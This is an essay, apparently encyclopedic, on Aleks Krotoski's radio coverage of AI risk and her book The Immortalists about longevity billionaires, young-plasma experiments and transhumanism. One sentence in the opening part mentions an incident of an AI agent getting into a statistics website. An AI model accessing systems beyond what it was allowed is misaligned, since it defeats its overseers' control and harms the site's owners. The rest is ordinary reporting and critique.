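Coxon's resignation is evidence of what he believes, and Hubinger's reply suggests that he isn't alone, but neither shows that they are right about the danger. The resignation does weaken the suspicion, which the programme had raised in January 2025, that frightening talk about AI mainly serves to distract people, because that explanation fits a company with something to sell better than a man giving up his job there.

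Krotoski and Fong still asked whether the warnings were "just more hype", but this time one guest, Stuart Russell, was there to argue that they weren't. Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI and believes the risks are serious but avoidable. The security expert Bruce Schneier spoke about immediate threats to digital infrastructure and the measures people were taking against them. The series kept its interest in present harms and stopped treating catastrophic risk mainly as a story. The incidents justified some of that change, but an agent getting into a statistics website is far less serious than the end of humanity, so Russell's case for the larger risk still depends on argument.

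A week later the presenters asked, *Why aren't AI companies being stopped?* They looked at the culture of Silicon Valley, which Krotoski had criticised in *The Immortalists* (2025), her book on the longevity movement. They also looked at whether existing laws can hold to account the few frontier companies that build the most capable AI systems. The question could lead a listener to assume that somebody is able to stop AI, and so to conclude wrongly that somebody would have stopped it by now if it were really dangerous.

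The guest, Meetali Jain, directs the Tech Justice Law Project and has taken some of the biggest technology companies to court. The background to the episode includes lawsuits over alleged harm to children. The BBC Radio 4 notes include a statement from Character.ai, a chatbot company, that it had settled all claims with the families suing it. A settlement can compensate a family sooner than a trial would, but no court then decides whether the company was liable, so the next family to sue has no judgment to rely on.

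### Her own views

A presenter's questions are poor evidence of her opinions, and guests speak for themselves. Krotoski set out her own view of AI most fully in the University of Surrey interview, which is undated and so can't be taken as her response to the events of 2026.

She said there that she was hearing many of the same arguments and fears about AI as she had heard about the digital world in general. The difference, she thought, was that people could build their own tools for the early internet, even though they felt great pressure to go online, whereas a small group, "responsible for ChatGPT, Claude, etc", determines how everyone else uses AI. This continues her argument about designers in *Untangling the Web*, and she again avoids technological determinism by attributing the power to particular people.

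Her contrast with the early web is fair if it means the 1990s, when anyone with some patience could put up a page. It is weaker for the web of Google and Amazon, which she had examined in "The Cost of Free". AI is also less closed than she suggests. The Chinese company DeepSeek, the subject of an episode in June 2025, released a model that others could study and modify, and built it for much less than its American rivals had spent. The October 2026 programme on British AI, however, was about a country that has plenty of expertise but lacks the computing power and energy to train the most advanced models. On balance, she is probably right about concentration, at least for the most advanced models.

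Even if AI resembles the internet, fears about it may not prove as exaggerated as Krotoski thinks the earlier ones were. Her before-and-after comparison never showed that the web had no effect, and people can have the same fear about two things when only one is dangerous. The concentration of control, which she regards as new, is also a reason to expect a different outcome.

Krotoski recalled that when Facebook and Twitter were new, people who didn't see the point could leave them alone. Her advice for AI is the same: "Use it if it's useful for you." But earlier in the conversation she had said that AI is increasingly difficult to refuse because it has become so embedded in daily life. Her advice is easier to follow with some uses of AI than others. A writer can decide whether to open a chatbot, and Krotoski has used AI for first drafts and to organise her thoughts. She dislikes the AI summaries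 in search engines because they are inaccurate, but they can appear at the top of the page whether or not a user has asked for one. The young people in "Are Gen Z Already Over AI?" (September 2026) had even less choice, as BBC Radio 4 says they were told they would never get a job without learning to use it.

Krotoski gave a good example of the problem herself. She and her colleagues were making a programme about people who happily use AI to write emails but don't like receiving emails written by AI. She called this hypocrisy and explained it as a psychological disconnect, in which people are glad to use a tool but don't want anyone to use it on them. This may be less hypocritical than she thinks. "Use it if it's useful" is advice for the sender, who has chosen to save time. The recipient has no say and may give the message more attention than the sender did.

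This also affects the idea behind the series. Explaining how AI works can help people who have handed over their agency because the technology seems magical. It does much less for a job applicant when the employer uses software to sort applications, because she may understand the software perfectly and still be unable to avoid it.

Krotoski told the University of Surrey that she couldn't say whether AI would be good or bad for society. She thought people were already more comfortable alone with their devices, but that AI might help them communicate better. She added that AI dates back to the 1950s and is much more than language models, and that many of its other aspects are positive. Still, she described the book she was writing, about what remains human in a world of AI, as "a timely reminder that we're going to be ok".

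The two statements are compatible if "ok" means only that people will still be recognisably human, with friendships, jealousies and jokes, even in a society that AI has made worse. That reading would fit *Untangling the Web*, but it would offer little comfort to someone who has lost a job or been scammed. If "ok" means that things will turn out well, or at least that nothing terrible will happen, she was making the kind of prediction she had just declined to make.

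She was confident because she believed human beings are much more adaptable than machines. People have adjusted to the telephone, electricity and the web, which gives her view some support. But they did so over years, by making mistakes and correcting them, and a catastrophe of the kind Coxon and Russell have in mind might leave no time for that.

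## The Immortalists, 2025

Bodley Head published Krotoski's *The Immortalists: The Death of Death and the Race for Eternal Life* in October 2025. The book is about people she calls immortalists, who would rather defeat ageing and death than adapt to them. Some want to keep repairing the body, while others hope to leave it behind and live on as software.

People have long wanted to live forever. The Sumerian king Gilgamesh seeks eternal life in one of the first stories written down, and Chinese alchemists mixed elixirs for their emperors. Wendy Grossman, in net.wars' *The Arizona way of death*, says Krotoski starts the modern story in 1992, when the scientist Cynthia Kenyon found a way to extend the life of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. The finding raised the possibility that people could live longer too, which interested researchers, billionaires and con artists.

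### From radio to print

The book probably grew out of *The Immortals*, a ten-part series that Krotoski's company made for BBC Radio 4 in 2023. She doesn't say so on her web pages about the book and the series, but both are about technology investors who want to solve ageing, and both deal with transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. In the ninth episode, "Nerd Rapture", she told the story of Emile, who had spent a decade among transhumanist researchers. According to the series notes, Emile asked whether the movement was becoming radicalised, and harassment and threats followed.

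Krotoski notes on her page about *The Immortals* that global life expectancy doubled in a century, and asks whether it could happen again. The first doubling is limited evidence that it could, because much of the increase came from saving babies and children, who went on to live for decades. Curing one disease in a woman of 85 usually adds much less time to her life, because another is likely to kill her before long.

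Krotoski said in *Our Millennia-long Obsession with Immortality* (2026), a radio interview with Australia's ABC, that she had expected to write about drugs and health regimes, but people kept bringing up transhumanism. She had come across the idea around 2003 as a Guardian reporter, decided it was a fringe enthusiasm and "looked away for almost two decades".

### The people she met

Vilanova (2026), in a review also called *The Immortalists*, describes Krotoski meeting James Strole, the director of RAADfest (Revolution Against Aging and Death), a longevity conference. Vilanova says he charges hundreds or thousands of dollars for treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration hasn't approved. Grossman recognised him. Decades earlier, she had been the token sceptic on a television programme with Strole and two other people, both now dead, who claimed that a "cellular awakening" had made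 them immortal.

Celine Halioua, a more conventional figure, works on treating ageing in dogs and hopes this will lead to similar treatments for people. Krotoski also interviewed Irina Conboy and Dobri Kiprov, who study plasma, the liquid part of blood. Others in the book sell AI wellness apps or want to upload their minds to computers.

Smith-Ruiu (2025), in *Big tech's futile attempt to kill death*, a review for the New Statesman, explains that mind uploading depends on two assumptions. One, which he traces to John Locke, is that a person continues for as long as their consciousness does. The other is that consciousness could run on silicon as well as on neurons. Even if both are true, a woman whose mind was perfectly copied to a computer would still be in her own body, and would still die. Smith-Ruiu finds Krotoski less interested in uploading than in the implants, prostheses and apps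 that people already use.

### Bryan Johnson's plasma

Bryan Johnson, the best-known person in the book, made his fortune from the payments company Braintree. He now spends about $2 million a year trying to lower his biological age, an estimate of how much his body has aged, regardless of his date of birth. He gets up at 4.30, takes more than a hundred supplements, and lets an algorithm decide what he eats and how he exercises.

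Johnson's plan depends on "longevity escape velocity", named after the speed a rocket needs to leave the Earth. Suppose a woman of 60 can expect to live another 25 years. If medical progress adds three months to that each year, she still loses nine months a year, and dies at about 93. If progress adds a full year every year, her remaining time never shrinks. Johnson hopes to stay healthy until that happens. He can't tell from his own measurements whether it will, and Krotoski told ABC that the approach "puts a lot of faith in technology".

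The case for young plasma came from experiments in which researchers joined the blood vessels of an old mouse to those of a young one and saw signs of regeneration in the old mouse's brain and muscles. A transfusion of young plasma might help people if young blood contains something beneficial, but if it only dilutes something harmful in old blood, a neutral fluid would work just as well. The old mouse could also use the young one's liver and kidneys, which a transfusion doesn't provide.

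Mikhail (2023), in *Tech CEO Bryan Johnson admits he saw 'no benefits'*, reported for Fortune that Johnson had six monthly exchanges, each of one litre of young plasma. An adult has about three litres, so each exchange replaced at most a third of his. His 17-year-old son supplied the plasma for one exchange, and Johnson gave his own plasma to his 70-year-old father. Johnson's team of more than 30 doctors had approved the procedure as a possible way to affect age-related decline in the brain.

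In July 2023 Johnson announced that he had stopped, reporting "no benefits detected". He suggested that young plasma might still help biologically older people, but his father's results were not yet available.

This is weak evidence that young plasma doesn't work. Johnson was in his forties and had no obvious decline to reverse, so even a useful treatment might have shown no benefit in six months. He was also following a strict diet and taking many supplements, and there was no control subject who did the same without the plasma. Krotoski called learning from his experience in this way "bad science".

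A good result would have been just as hard to trust. Suppose a man has a treatment that does nothing, then takes 100 independent measurements, each with a 5 per cent chance of seeming to improve by luck. On average, five will seem to improve, and the chance that at least one will is over 99 per cent. Someone determined to find a benefit could easily have announced one, and Johnson deserves credit for not doing so.

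Krotoski tells the story of Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard, a distinguished doctor in his seventies who injected himself with an extract of animal testicles and announced that his vigour had returned within a week. Later trials put this down to the placebo effect, but by then hundreds of men around Europe had undergone the procedure.

The Californian start-up Ambrosia began selling young plasma in 2017 for $8,000 a litre and closed in 2019, when the FDA warned that such treatments had no proven benefit and carried risks. The biochemist Charles Brenner called Johnson's experiment "gross, evidence-free, and relatively dangerous". Vilanova says people advertise Conboy's work as though it were a finished product, but Conboy herself has said that slowing ageing is more complex than looking for regenerative factors in blood.

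Johnson returned to plasma treatment in October 2024. According to UnHerd's *In defence of Bryan Johnson's search for eternal youth* (2024), he had his own plasma removed and replaced with albumin, a blood protein. This makes more sense if dilution caused the benefit in mice, but an experiment on one man can't show that it did.

### Engineer's syndrome

Krotoski calls the thinking behind all this "engineer's syndrome", the belief that engineering can solve any complex problem. In Intelligence Squared's *Could Silicon Valley Billionaires Cure Aging?* (2026), a podcast interview, she traced part of it to information theory, the mathematics Claude Shannon developed for measuring messages in bits. Technologists came to think of the body as information too, and smartwatches and health trackers gave them plenty of data about it. If the body is a machine that runs on data, ageing looks like a fault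 that somebody with enough data and computing power can fix.

The last step is the weak one. Forecasters can measure a hurricane in great detail but can't stop it. Krotoski's own objection is that numbers leave out much of what matters, including a person's state of mind, and are easy to misread. Stress or pregnancy can make a biomarker worse when nothing is wrong, which may be very upsetting for someone who relies on the numbers. Doctors rely on numbers too, and high blood pressure is worth knowing about, but her objection applies to people who treat a better number as the goal.

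She also argues that treating ageing as a failure is hard on people who are already old, and that money spent on defeating it should go towards helping them now. The argument about money is stronger for public funds than for private ones, since a billionaire who gave up on immortality might spend the money on luxuries instead.

Penguin, the publisher, names Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman among those financing the quest for eternal life, which it describes as something they would "own and control". This resembles Krotoski's worry that a few companies control AI. But a few owners don't always keep control of a drug. Metformin, an old diabetes drug that many longevity enthusiasts take, is now cheap. Plasma exchange is more likely to stay expensive, because it needs a clinic and, if the plasma is to be young, young donors.

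### Transhumanists, effective altruists and AI

Krotoski told ABC that transhumanists believe people have a right, and even a duty, to alter their bodies now. They hope this will hasten the singularity, the point at which technology becomes so advanced that humans merge with it. She lists their aims as superintelligence, super longevity and super happiness. Immortalists expect AI to work out how to fix the body, and they also expect to join with it, perhaps through brain implants such as those made by Musk's company Neuralink. According to Krotoski, anyone who declined would "just fade away".

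She scorned the forecasts and said that Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the singularity, always puts it ten years away. That is unfair to Kurzweil, who gave 2045 as the date in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and has kept to it. Her claim that a "huge proportion" of people in Silicon Valley would call themselves transhumanists rests on her impression as an experienced reporter, not on a count.

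Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Krotoski grouped them with longtermists, who give great weight to people not yet born. She told Intelligence Squared that both put billions of future lives ahead of immediate needs, using a hyper-rational kind of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Grossman says that longtermism appears in the book as a justification for almost anything.

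Krotoski considers the faith in technological salvation "100% religion". Watching a man work the crowd at a longevity conference, she felt as if she were at an evangelical revival. She asked the immortalists what would happen after they succeeded, and by her account none had an answer.

This alarmed her because she thought technologists had made the same mistake before. She told ABC that the fallout from earlier technology included "decline of democracies, increase in populism", so its makers could no longer plead ignorance. In 2013 she had claimed that the internet was not doing anything to people. She could still say that the makers, not the machines, were responsible, but she now thought the effects were large.

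### Washington and Próspera

According to Grossman, the book becomes more serious when the immortalists turn to lobbying and gain a foothold in the second Trump White House. Some of the resulting policies may be good, such as efforts to extend "healthspan", the years a person spends in good health. Grossman was more worried by a push to bring untested anti-ageing treatments under Right to Try, the American law that lets some patients with life-threatening illnesses take drugs that regulators haven't approved.

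In the early 2020s the World Health Organization considered listing ageing as a cause of death. Doing so would have made it easier to argue that everyone has a fatal condition and so should have the right to try a cure for it. The organisation doesn't write American law, but lobbyists could have cited it as an authority. Krotoski also thought the listing could harm old people, because society might start to treat old age as an illness.

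At the end of the book, Johnson gets round the rules another way, by flying to Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras, for a $25,000 injection of what Vilanova describes as a hormone that "may delay the onset of aging". Krotoski's page on the book mentions billionaires "building brand-new nations", which is too grand a description of Próspera. But even a zone is useful to immortalists if its rules are loose enough for a clinic to sell what it couldn't sell at home.

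### The reviews and the researchers' reply

Smith-Ruiu thought the reporting "utterly compelling" and read the book as a study of political theology, by which he meant a faith whose richest believers want to reshape government around it. In his view, the harm was that rich people try treatments privately and set the terms, while public institutions come under pressure to go along with them. He didn't think Krotoski was calling longevity research fraudulent. He thought the book was at its best when it examined the beliefs behind the wellness rituals.

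James Ball of the Guardian thought Krotoski was well placed to explain the movement and its social consequences. He wrote that she "shows, rather than tells, and leaves the reader to decide". Although the book may be written that way, she told ABC that she wanted to understand what these people imagine for the future "so that we can say no".

The Financial Times called the book entertaining and insightful. Its reviewer, Stephen Cave, was already familiar with her argument, since Krotoski admires and draws on his own book on immortality. In New Scientist, Graham Lawton found her portrait "eye-opening, entertaining and disturbing". He added that in all his years covering ageing research he had paid little attention to the fringes she describes.

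Longevity researchers could make much of that remark, since most of them aren't trying to abolish death. Undark's *Book Review*, about Peter Ward's *The Price of Immortality*, reports that Ward found researchers less interested in immortality than in helping people stay active to the end. In *Venki Ramakrishnan on the cutting edge of anti-ageing science*, the biologist says that a revolutionary breakthrough is possible, but that science generally advances step by step. The case for this more modest work is strong. Age raises the risk of cancer, heart disease and dementia, so a drug that slowed ageing might delay all three, whereas a cure for one would leave the patient exposed to the others.

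Krotoski partly addresses this reply. She includes scientists such as Halioua and Conboy, and told ABC that the scientific side of the field tries to keep its distance from the transhumanists, although until about a decade ago they were "all swimming in the same pool". On The Longevity Loop Podcast she said her subject was how Silicon Valley has "co-opted" the longevity industry, which implies that the industry had some value of its own. Still, a reader who remembers mainly Johnson and RAADfest will have a poor idea of what most researchers do.

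Krotoski's complaint about ageism also needs more care when applied to people trying to improve health in old age. A doctor who treats arthritis isn't insulting people who have it, and a researcher who wants 80-year-olds to be able to climb the stairs isn't calling old age a failure. Her worry about ownership is much harder to answer this way, because a company could charge as much as it liked for ten more healthy years without promising anyone eternal life.
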